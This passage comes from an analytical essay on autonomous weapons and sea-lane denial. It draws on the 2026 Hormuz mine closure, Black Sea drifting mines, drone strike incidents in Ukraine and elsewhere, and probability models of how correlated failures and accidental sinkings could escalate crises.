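|---|---|---|---|
| Week to 11 September | About 20 | 6 | Schuler |
| Four days to 24 September | About 30 | Single digits | JMIC |
| 8–11 November | About 34 | Single to low double digits | JMIC |

The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC) issues security updates to merchant ships. The September figures come from its update of 24 September (JMIC, 2026), and the November figures from its update of 12 November (JMIC, 2026). Even when both columns are added together, traffic is at most about a third of the 2025 average.

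Oil exports have recovered more than ship traffic. The tracking firm Kpler estimated that 9.25 million barrels a day were passing through the strait in late November, 54% of the pre-war level, according to FleetLeaks' *Hormuz Strait Oil Throughput Falls to 54% of Prewar Levels* (2026). Another firm, Vortexa, put total oil exports from the Gulf states that month at more than 83% of their pre-war average, according to gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026). Vortexa's figure also includes exports from Oman, whose main ports lie outside the strait, and oil that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can pipe around it.

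The strait has been closed to ordinary traffic, but some ships still get through. In *No Lights, No Radio*, Longley (2026) interviewed a tanker captain who had spent three months mostly shuttling oil through it. His crew often sailed at night with no navigation lights, no phones and only one radar, sometimes a mile from the Omani coast, and took bearings from lighthouses. American officers had been working with shipping companies since early summer to plot routes around the mines. A navy with enough ships and aircraft can keep a good deal of oil moving this way, but it can hardly match the 138 ships a day that used to cross without help.

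### What Iran intended and what it could not undo

Iran certainly meant to close the strait. It is using the closure as ordinary coercion, and still says that it won't restore normal shipping until the United States ends the war and its blockade of Iranian ports, as Al-Monitor's *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026) reported on 2 December.

The US Navy thinks Iran also wanted to steer traffic. Its chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said in a July interview that the mines were mostly there to push ships over to Iran's side of the strait, where Iran could control them and eventually charge tolls (Capaccio and Ruffini 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). In March, The Maritime Executive had expected Iran to treat mines as a last resort, because they would endanger the tankers carrying its own oil to China. Caudle's account explains why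 Iran laid them anyway. Contact mines can't distinguish between ships, but Iran could spare the ones it favoured by mining the middle of the strait and keeping a lane open near its coast.

Iran seems to have lost control of how long the danger lasted. In April, Trump made a temporary ceasefire conditional on the "full, immediate and safe" reopening of the strait. If the New York Times's sources were right, Iran could not have met this condition even if it had agreed to everything else. This matters for stability between rivals because a threat is useful in bargaining only if the side making it can withdraw it. A government that has lost track of its mines may seem to be negotiating in bad faith.

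The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because it comes mainly from unnamed American officials, who had reason to portray Iran as incompetent. Gharibabadi later implied that Iran knew exactly where its mines were, but he also had a motive to say so, since Iran was then trying to persuade ships to ask its permission. *Iran says ships hit mines in Hormuz, warns vessels to coordinate passage* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in November Iran offered to reopen the strait within 48 hours of Washington meeting its conditions. That offer is hard to reconcile with a strait full of lost mines, because nobody could sweep 80 mines in two days. Either Iran believed by then that few mines remained, or it was counting on ships to use routes that avoided them.

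The Hormuz closure was therefore deliberate, though part of it was plausibly unintended. It supports the claim that a state can lose the ability to reopen a lane, but it is not an example of a lane closing when nobody wanted it closed.

### Mines, missiles, drones and tolls

The strait was already shut to most Western ships before the first reported mine, because Iran was threatening them with missiles, drones and boats full of explosives. The mines therefore caused at most part of the loss of traffic.

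Insurance prices offer a better test, since the number of mines and the amount of shooting did not rise and fall together, and prices followed the missiles and drones much more closely than the mines. gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026) reports that premiums had been as high as 10% at the height of the conflict but fell below 2% before the attacks of early July, while about 80 mines were lying in the old lanes. When the attacks resumed, premiums rose to between 2% and 6% and visible traffic almost stopped, although nobody had reported a large new minefield. A week after the Americans announced that they had cleared the lanes, the premium still reached 10%.

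JMIC's two official incident updates from September and November list seven attacks in total. JMIC attributed six to drones or projectiles and none to a mine, and named no weapon for the seventh. By early December the IMO had confirmed at least 147 incidents of damage to ships and 26 deaths in and around the strait since the war began. An analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy counted at least 18 attacks on crude oil tankers in November. If US forces were helping about 1,000 ships through each month, as JMIC's figures suggest, that is roughly one attack for every 55 assisted passages. The comparison is crude, because some attacks happened elsewhere and some ships crossed without help, but it shows that missiles and drones could account for premiums of several per cent without any mines.

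Ships also stayed away because Iran demanded that they ask permission before crossing and sometimes charged a toll, so an owner might have been avoiding the politics or the fee rather than the danger. The American blockade stopped other ships. JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026) described it as covering every ship bound for an Iranian port, whatever its flag, and by 11 November US forces had turned back nearly 150 ships.

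The mines still mattered. They took the wide central lanes out of use and forced ships into two narrower routes, where Iran could find them more easily or charge them. After the sweep, JMIC was still warning captains in September about drifting or uncharted mines, and in November about attempts to lay more. Iran risks little by making a false claim as long as captains think it might be true. It can also blame a mine for damage done by a missile, and the owner of a burning tanker may not be able to prove otherwise for days. State A would be in the opposite position, because few people would believe it when it truthfully said that its stray drones were an accident.

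### Drifting mines in the Black Sea

Drifting mines in the Black Sea have reached the waters of countries that were not at war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine mined the approaches to its ports to prevent a landing. In March, Russia's security service said that about 420 Ukrainian mines had broken loose in storms. Ukraine called this disinformation and accused Russia of setting mines adrift. Within days, a drifting mine appeared near the northern end of the Bosphorus, the strait that runs through Istanbul, and Turkey briefly stopped traffic while navy divers dealt with it. Romanian divers destroyed another off their coast.

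Turkey and Romania had done nothing to provoke the drifting mines, which makes this case closer to unintended area denial than Hormuz is, provided the mines broke loose in a storm and whoever laid them lost control of the area they endangered. But accounts differ, and if Russia released the mines on purpose, it meant to endanger neighbouring countries. Who laid the mines was also a central question in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, and it is no easier to answer when a mine has drifted hundreds of kilometres.

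The effect on shipping was much smaller. Ships kept sailing to Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria. A mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in September 2022, and in December 2023 another struck the *Vyssos*, a bulk carrier heading to a Danube port to load grain, and injured two of its crew. Ukraine's own ports closed at the start of the war, but mines were only part of the cause, because Russia's navy was also blockading them.

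Geography explains some of the difference. A few dozen mines in an open sea are much less dangerous to any one ship than the same number in a strait, and lookouts can sometimes spot a floating mine in daylight. The neighbouring navies could also hunt mines without coming under fire. Even so, Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria did not agree on a joint clearance force until January 2024, almost two years after the first mines drifted ashore.

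### What autonomous weapons would change

Plans for blocking a sea with drones already exist. In 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China tried to invade Taiwan. Large numbers of unmanned craft would delay the invasion fleet for about a month while other forces arrived. The details are secret, including how many of the craft, if any, would choose their own targets. The strait is one of the world's main trade routes, so a drone that stayed too long or left its intended area would soon encounter merchant ships.

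Unlike mines, such weapons could move under their own power. That could make them safer, as a drone can hold its position against a current and leave at a set time. But a faulty drone can also travel a long way. Suppose a loose mine drifts at half a knot and a stray drone travels at five knots. After a day, the mine could be anywhere within 12 nautical miles of its last known position and the drone anywhere within 120. The area to search is a hundred times larger for the drone, at least until it reaches a coast or its battery runs out. In November, JMIC was still reporting interference with satellite navigation in Hormuz, the same kind of interference that sent State A's drones into the wrong lane.

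Clearing a lane would also be less effective against armed drones, because they can move. A lane swept of mines stays clear until somebody lays more, and other navies can watch for minelayers, but armed drones could re-enter the lane by themselves. The boat that the Americans destroyed on 29 November is an intermediate case, an unmanned craft carrying ordinary mines. Iran could lose it without losing a crew, which makes it easier to keep trying.

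A weapon that picks its targets could, in principle, spare merchant ships. During the Cold War, the US Navy had a weapon called CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed, which listened for submarines and was designed to ignore surface ships. State B's tanker captains could have kept sailing if they had been sure that State A's drones would attack only patrol boats. But they would have needed to trust software that they could not inspect, made by a rival with every reason to exaggerate its accuracy. Ships under threat are also harder to recognise, because they behave differently from the peacetime traffic on which a drone may have been trained. Tankers in Hormuz have been crossing at night without lights or transponders, close to shore, and sometimes among naval forces.

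Recall is the clearest potential advantage of drones over mines, but it could also be the most misleading one. A state that can order its weapons home could reopen a lane in hours, without a sweep, and could offer to do so in negotiations. Radio signals barely travel underwater, however, so a submerged drone may have to surface or come close to a relay to receive the order. The limits that made Horowitz doubt that small undersea vehicles could threaten missile submarines would also make those vehicles less likely to receive an order to stop.

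Even when a recall works, other people have to be convinced that it did. Suppose State A announces that it has brought its drones back, and satellite pictures show 29 of the 30 in harbour. The last one may have sunk, run out of battery, or stayed in the lane with a live warhead. State A may not know which. An insurer in London certainly won't know, and will charge for the next voyage based on the risk that the drone is still there.

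## How one error can kill many people

Seven drones hit State B's ferry within a minute. If each attack had needed an officer's approval, the officer might have seen the first explosion and refused the second attack. Scharre captures this difference in his measure of danger, "damage potential", which is the amount of harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it.

### A ceiling on wrongful attacks

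In Scharre's account, damage potential depends on how destructive each attack is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to step in. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs scores much higher than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. He doesn't give a formula, but three of these factors set a simple upper limit:

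wrongful attacks ≤ the smaller of N and r × T

Here N is the number of munitions available, r is the number of attacks per minute, and T is the number of minutes between the first wrongful attack and the moment somebody halts the weapon.

Suppose a battery has 200 munitions and makes 12 attacks a minute, and its crew needs 10 minutes to halt it. It can make at most 12 × 10 = 120 attacks in that time. Halving the time to halt would lower the maximum to 60, while halving the ammunition would lower it only to 100. If the crew needed 20 minutes, the battery could use all 200 munitions before they halted it, running out after 16 minutes and 40 seconds.

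The time to halt includes noticing the problem, working out what is wrong and getting an order through. If the crew took eight minutes to notice the problem, as long as the operators at Three Mile Island took to find the closed valve, the battery could make 96 attacks in that time.

How people control the weapon largely determines T. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a run of errors ends when the operator stops approving attacks. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon may step in too late if the weapon acts faster than people can react. Scharre compares this to giving the passenger of a self-driving car a steering wheel to grab in dense traffic at motorway speed, which he calls "merely the illusion of control". If the weapon is out of contact, T lasts as long as the weapon can keep operating, and often only its ammunition limits the harm. A faulty Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, because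 it destroys itself in the attack. Scharre imagines a reusable drone with the same radar seeker and several missiles, which could stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

The number of wrongful attacks will usually be well below the ceiling, since a weapon may come across few objects that it mistakes for targets, and some of its shots will miss. The ceiling is also a limit on attacks, not deaths. State A's seven attacks killed 300 people because they all hit a full ferry, whereas seven attacks on parked lorries might have killed nobody.

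### When every weapon makes the same mistake

Scharre argues that militaries should add up the damage that all copies of a weapon operating at one time could do, because copies with the same flaw can fail together. A shared flaw has little effect on the average number of errors but makes the worst case much worse.

Compare two fleets of 1,000 weapons. In one, each weapon has a 0.1% chance of making a wrongful attack, and the errors are independent, like a thousand separate dice. In the other, all the weapons share a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of appearing during a deployment, and if it appears, every weapon makes one wrongful attack. Both fleets average one wrongful attack per deployment (1,000 × 0.001), but the outcomes are very different:

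| Wrongful attacks in one deployment | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% |
| At least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 | 1 in 10^3000 | 0.1% |

In about one of every thousand deployments, the fleet with the shared flaw will make 1,000 wrongful attacks at once, which the fleet with independent errors will effectively never do.

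The more dangerous fleet also looks safer. After 100 deployments, a navy with the independent fleet would have seen about 100 errors and would know it had a problem. A navy with the more dangerous fleet would have a 90% chance of having seen no errors, and its officers might reasonably conclude that the weapons were ready for wider use.

A shared flaw can also cause wrongful attacks faster than a crew can stop them. If one weapon in a thousand malfunctions, the rate of wrongful attacks is limited to what that weapon can carry out. If all 1,000 meet the same trigger at once, they could make 1,000 attacks in the first minute, too soon for a crew that needs ten minutes to react to prevent any of them.

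Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. A shared flaw causes harm only in the weapons that encounter the conditions that trigger it, and weapons spread over a large area will encounter different conditions. All thirty of State A's drones had the same software, but only seven hit the ferry.

Scharre writes that one officer's error can kill a great many people, but that thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same error. He is probably right about errors of perception, but his argument is less convincing when everyone has had the same training or sees the same wrong information. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the system, and one false track appeared on several batteries' screens. People still have an advantage in such cases, because they usually act one after another, and news of the first mistake may reach the others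 in time.

### Four incidents

No autonomous weapon is known to have made close to 120 wrongful attacks. In the two deadliest incidents that writers cite in this debate, people chose the targets.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air flight 655 from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship had Aegis, an automated combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. The crew mistook the climbing airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. Their captain ordered them to fire, and the ship launched two missiles.

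The evidence about who decided is good because the ship's computers recorded what Aegis displayed, including that the aircraft was climbing. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the system had worked and that the crew, under great stress, had misread correct data. The Navy was investigating itself, but this finding reflected poorly on its own officers.

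The case supports automating weapons at least as well as it supports the warnings against automation for which it is sometimes cited. A machine that acted on its own altitude readings would not have concluded that the aircraft was descending, though it might have fired for some other reason. The case does show that the number of attacks is a poor guide to the number of deaths, since the crew attacked only once, in error, and killed 290 people.

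In 2026, during the war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed about 120 children. AI was involved in choosing targets, but nobody outside the American government can yet say how much it mattered. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described how Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, had helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blamed the strike on old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

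Palantir has responded that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on each strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

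If those accounts are right, Minab was not an autonomous attack, but it suggests that keeping a person in the decision may offer less protection than the ceiling implies. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared the work, but each may have had little time to question what the system showed. And if a database still lists a school as a military building, a reviewer who checks the target against the same database will miss the error, which would be a correlated failure even with a person approving every strike.

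The two incidents from Ukraine involved much more autonomy and far fewer deaths. In June 2026 a report emerged that Ukrainian forces had tested a group of ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI, and attacked with no human involved in the final decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the death toll at two or more, all soldiers.

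If this happened as described, the drones were autonomous weapons by any common definition, because software chose whom to kill within an area that the people launching them had selected. But the claim comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with an obvious interest in making drones sound effective. He said of the selected area that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Kyiv had not confirmed the test by mid-August, and Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with no data link may leave no operator logs or video to check. Later that month the New York Times reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, had spoken of a Ukrainian test of full autonomy, which makes Kokhanovskyy's story more plausible. Nothing in the story suggests an error, though, since the drones apparently killed the kind of people their operators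 wanted to kill.

The evidence is better for a strike in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station there, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. In the wreckage, investigators found a small Nvidia computer and no antennas, so nobody could have been steering the drone by radio. The computer's data was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it included pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

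Nvidia confirmed that the computers in photographs of recovered drones were its Jetson Orin, a cheap module sold to students and start-ups. The rest of the technical account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

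It is less clear that the drone was fully autonomous, as the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) says. People had picked the petrol station, and the tanks at one named site might well count as a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definitions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes the opposite view, that the operators had chosen a category of target. Both descriptions fit the known facts, and which is right depends on how strictly the software limited the drone to that site.

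The drone failed to get round a building, which is a navigation error, so the software may not have mistaken anyone for a target. If it had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks in a city and perhaps killed more people. The three deaths may have been unplanned, but they were a foreseeable result of attacking a petrol station.

In these cases, weapons that chose their own targets are known to have killed fewer than ten people, and neither Ukrainian case clearly shows the software attacking the wrong thing. The claim that a shared flaw could kill thousands is still an inference from arithmetic and from how software works. But the low toll is weak reassurance, because militaries have only just begun to use such weapons, and most carry one small warhead. Kramer also reports the argument that weapons with AI could save civilians, since an artillery shell cannot detect what it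 is about to hit. That may be true of the average attack, but a fleet that kills fewer civilians on average can still kill far more on its worst day.

### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt and kill people. Russell said the film was meant to show that any autonomous weapon can become a weapon of mass destruction, "because you can launch as many as you want". The defence analyst Zachary Kallenborn examined that claim in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) and concluded that it holds for one kind of swarm, those that are both armed and fully autonomous.

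He defines a swarm as a group of drones that adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another, which excludes drones that merely fly at the same time under human direction or a fixed plan. Correlated failure could happen in either kind of group because it requires only shared software, but communication adds another way for drones to fail together. If one drone labels a ferry as a warship and sends that label to the rest, they may all act on it even if they would have identified the ferry correctly using their own cameras.

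In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn gave two reasons for the classification. The first is that the harm has no natural limit. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and the larger group could have caused mass casualties if every drone had carried a bomb. The second is that such a swarm cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. It has to distinguish a rifle from a rake, perhaps through branches or smoke, and judge whether a wounded soldier is still fighting. A person could in principle make those judgements for a few drones but not for thousands, so Kallenborn expects large swarms to choose their own targets.

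Neither ground is quite enough. An army can also fire thousands of artillery shells, and nobody calls artillery a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn rejects definitions based only on the size of the effect, because they would include large conventional bombs and chemical plants. A swarm differs from artillery in that a few people could launch all of it. Kallenborn's claim about telling people apart was a judgement about the AI of 2020, and better software could make it wrong, especially at sea, where he accepts that warships are easier to recognise. He also acknowledges that defences could weaken an attack, and thinks swarms would make poor strategic deterrents compared with nuclear weapons.

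The label "weapon of mass destruction" matters because some treaties use the term without defining it. The Seabed Treaty, for example, bans placing such weapons on the ocean floor, so it might cover an armed swarm waiting there. The term has no settled meaning, and one review found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke are more sceptical in a book chapter on military AI, but they are asking about a much larger disaster. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, and argue that swarms are unlikely to cause one in the near future. They accept that swarms could one day inflict mass casualties on cities. Kallenborn compared the possible harm to Hiroshima and Nagasaki rather than to the largest hydrogen bombs. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about where to set the threshold.

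Maas and colleagues cite a cost estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supposed that a killer microdrone might cost $100, that half of the drones would succeed, and that delivery would double the price. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones at $200 each, or $40 million. A Minuteman III nuclear missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. Maas and colleagues judge that swarms would be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Aguirre's $100 looks low for now, since the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone alone costs a few hundred dollars.

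Their other argument, that nobody could make enough drones, now looks wrong. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade. In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry announced plans to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. By July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky was saying that the country made 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At that rate, Ukraine makes 2,000 drones in less than two hours. Jane's was probably counting larger aircraft, so the comparison is not exact, but that difference could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

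Zelensky has reason to give a high figure, and independent counts are hard to find. The direction of change is not in doubt. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported that the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. (That is a rise of about 270%, and it measures deliveries to one agency rather than national production.)

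On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones, or about ten weeks of Ukraine's claimed output. The war suggests that these assumptions are far too generous. By Ukraine's count, roughly 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025 by weapons of every kind. If Ukraine used most of the 4.5 million drones it planned to buy, it used at least ten for each casualty, and more for each death. Civilians in an undefended city would be much easier to hit than dug-in soldiers, so an attack on them might take more than Aguirre's two drones per death but fewer than Ukraine has needed.

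The drones' limited range is a stronger objection than their numbers. Maas and colleagues were concerned with drones that can carry a lethal charge over a meaningful distance, and most of Ukraine's cannot fly far. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that production of long-range drones was about 300 a day in August, or roughly 110,000 a year, and that the plan is to reach 1,000 a day. Even the planned rate would yield only 365,000 a year. Each of those could kill several people, but they would have to get past air defences, and Maas and colleagues doubt that a state with nuclear weapons would see much point in trying. Their conclusion about a million deaths still seems right for the near future, although limited factory capacity is no longer a good reason for it.

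For an accident, annual output matters less than how many weapons with the same flaw are in the air at once. Long-range drones generally fly to coordinates that people have set. If a state gave them software that picked its own targets and launched 1,000 in a day, it would have the fleet in the calculation above. If a shared flaw then sent all of them to the wrong places and each killed three people, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia did, 3,000 people would die. That exceeds the thresholds of one or two thousand casualties that Kallenborn mentions but is only 0.3% of the million that Maas and colleagues require.

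## How an accident can escalate a crisis

On the morning after the ferry sinks, State B's leaders know that seven of State A's drones hit it within a minute, that 300 people are dead and that the shipping lane is still closed. They cannot see the jamming, the failed recall or the software error. They have to decide, perhaps quickly, whether State A did this on purpose.

### Accident or attack

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, shows how far the evidence should change their minds:

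odds of attack after the evidence = odds before it × how many times better the evidence fits an attack than an accident

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence is five times as likely if the sinking was a deliberate attack than if it was an accident. In calm times, State B's analysts might start from odds of 1 to 20 that such an incident was deliberate. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 20, or a 20% chance of an attack. In a crisis, after days of expecting an attack, they might start from even odds, and the same evidence would give 5 to 1, or about 83%. Analysts who reason soundly can therefore judge the same sinking to be a probable accident in calm times and a probable act of war in a crisis.

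Analysts can easily get the figure of five wrong when a single fault causes several hits. If they treated the seven hits as independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by five seven times, or by 78,125. Even in calm times, that would make the odds about 3,900 to 1 in favour of an attack. But if every drone runs the same software, the other six were likely to repeat the first one's mistake, so their hits add much less evidence. They still add some, since an attacker who wanted to sink the ferry might well send several drones. To officers used to human opponents, though, a correlated failure looks coordinated and so suggests a plan.

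Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to make a similar judgement in September 1983, when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more, and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. That reasoning would not have helped him if the same fault had produced five hundred false missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz calls the incident the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly triggering nuclear war.

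Some of State B's evidence also suggests an accident. A ferry has no military value, and a state starting a war would more likely have hit a naval base. A lack of further attacks would be more evidence of an accident, but State B can observe this only if it waits. If twelve quiet hours are three times as likely after an accident as after an opening attack, they lower the crisis odds of a deliberate attack from 5:1 to 5:3, or a probability of about 63%.

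### Why an explanation may not help

State A will presumably say that its drones malfunctioned, but a guilty state would probably say the same. If an innocent State A were certain to claim an accident, and a guilty one had a 90% chance of doing so, the claim would lower State B's estimate of the probability that State A is guilty only from 83% to 82%.

An explanation is more convincing if State A has to sacrifice something to give it. State A could hand over the drones' software and logs, but that might show State B how to defeat the rest of State A's fleet. The logs may not exist anyway. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, examines five hypothetical crises involving the United States. In one, an American drone identifies a Chinese air defence radar as hostile and fires first. Both systems are destroyed, so neither government can recover the records that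 might explain why the drone fired.

Iran did not accept the American explanation for the loss of Iran Air flight 655. The Forge, an Australian military journal, recounts that Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The article uses the case to show how people can mistake a machine's error for a deliberate act, but the error was human, since the ship's computers had displayed the correct data. Iran's disbelief did not lead to a wider war. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision because Iran's leaders believed it meant the United States was about to join the war against them. A government that believes a stronger rival has attacked it on purpose may back down.

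### The cost of waiting

Twenty-three of State A's drones are still at sea. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes how a state in this position might fear that weapons acting at machine speed could badly damage its forces before its leaders could make a decision, and so might feel pressure to strike first.

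How sure State B needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let W be the extra harm it suffers by waiting if more attacks are coming, and S the harm it causes itself by striking if the sinking was an accident. If p is the chance that the sinking was deliberate and more attacks will follow, striking has the lower expected cost when:

p × W > (1 − p) × S

If starting an unnecessary war and waiting too long are equally bad, State B should strike once p passes 50%, so 83% is more than enough. If an unnecessary war would be nine times worse, State B should hold back until p reaches 90%, and 83% is too low. A second-strike capability makes waiting less dangerous. Real leaders don't calculate like this, but they do weigh the risk of an unnecessary war against the risk of waiting too long.

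Horowitz adds that states afraid of losing a fast conventional war could adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launch on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles land) or giving local commanders advance authority to fire. Hurried leaders also rely more on snap judgement. But he also points out that faster machines might detect a launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think, and that nuclear states have already planned for the possibility of losing a conventional war.

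The sinking is over, so State B can take days to choose its response. But the closed shipping lane gets more expensive every day, and State A cannot reopen it because it has lost contact with the drones. State B must either put up with the closure or clear the lane by force, which means sending warships towards State A's naval base to destroy drones that have orders to attack State B's patrol boats. State A's officers may not know where their drones have gone, and they would see an enemy fleet approaching their harbour and shooting at their weapons.

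Governments have used force over mined or closed waters before. In April 1988, four days after an Iranian mine nearly sank the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf, American forces destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank several vessels. In May 1967, Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel had said it would treat as an act of war. Israel attacked two weeks later, though Egyptian troops massing in Sinai had also alarmed it. The United States and Israel were both responding to deliberate acts, and we can only guess whether they would have been more patient with a closure they believed to be accidental.

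### When machines react to machines

So far only State A's machines have fired. If State B also has armed drones in the strait, they may respond before its leaders have heard about the ferry. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a crisis, each programmed to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, before the other side can destroy it. One swarm might misidentify a glint of sunlight as a rocket's flame and fire, and the other would then fire back.

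A civilian example is an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. Each program worked as its owner had set it up, and the absurd price came from their interaction. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed the price.

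In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked whether the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash might be a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control. Exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades after the crash of May 2010, but military losses such as a sunk ship could not be reversed.

In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. A price can keep rising indefinitely, but drones run out of ammunition. Two fleets of thirty single-use drones can make at most sixty attacks. The fleets also have to be within range of each other, and a boat may take hours to get there, while a market order arrives in milliseconds. Both fleets might be wrecked before an officer could intervene, but someone would still have to decide to send more weapons, unless the software could also call on missiles and aircraft held in reserve. Nobody has documented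 a runaway exchange of this kind between real weapons.

Autonomous weapons could also make a fight harder to stop. A commander who wants to end one may ease off and hope the other side notices. RAND warns that weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might use the lull to attack. Leys doubts that experience would solve the problem, because both sides keep replacing their systems, and lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to their replacements.

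### Strikes near nuclear forces

Some radars, communication networks and air defences serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state may misread an attack on them as an attack on its nuclear forces. RAND's example is a war in the Baltic region around 2030. Russia has invaded, and NATO tries to push the invaders out by sending swarms of autonomous weapons to destroy air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Moscow may think NATO is disabling the networks Russia's nuclear arsenal depends on, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can.

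That would be inadvertent escalation, but a targeting error could have the same result. For instance, a drone built to home in on air defence radars might target an early-warning radar that emits a similar signal. Altmann and Sauer argue that small drones could frighten a nuclear power even if they couldn't disarm it. They could damage exposed parts such as antennas, sensors and air intakes, and that possibility alone would make rivals more nervous.

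The war in Ukraine has tested part of this argument. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and in June 2025 others destroyed several of the bombers that can carry Russia's nuclear missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to either attack, so hitting a nuclear-related target does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a disarming strike to follow. Moscow would have more reason to fear one after an attack by American drones.

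### Weapons that miss the ceasefire

If a state cannot recall its weapons, they may keep attacking after the two governments agree to stop fighting. The state therefore cannot offer the believable assurance that, in Schelling's view, every threat needs. In one of Leys's scenarios, an American undersea drone that has not received notice of the ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser, and peace talks collapse.

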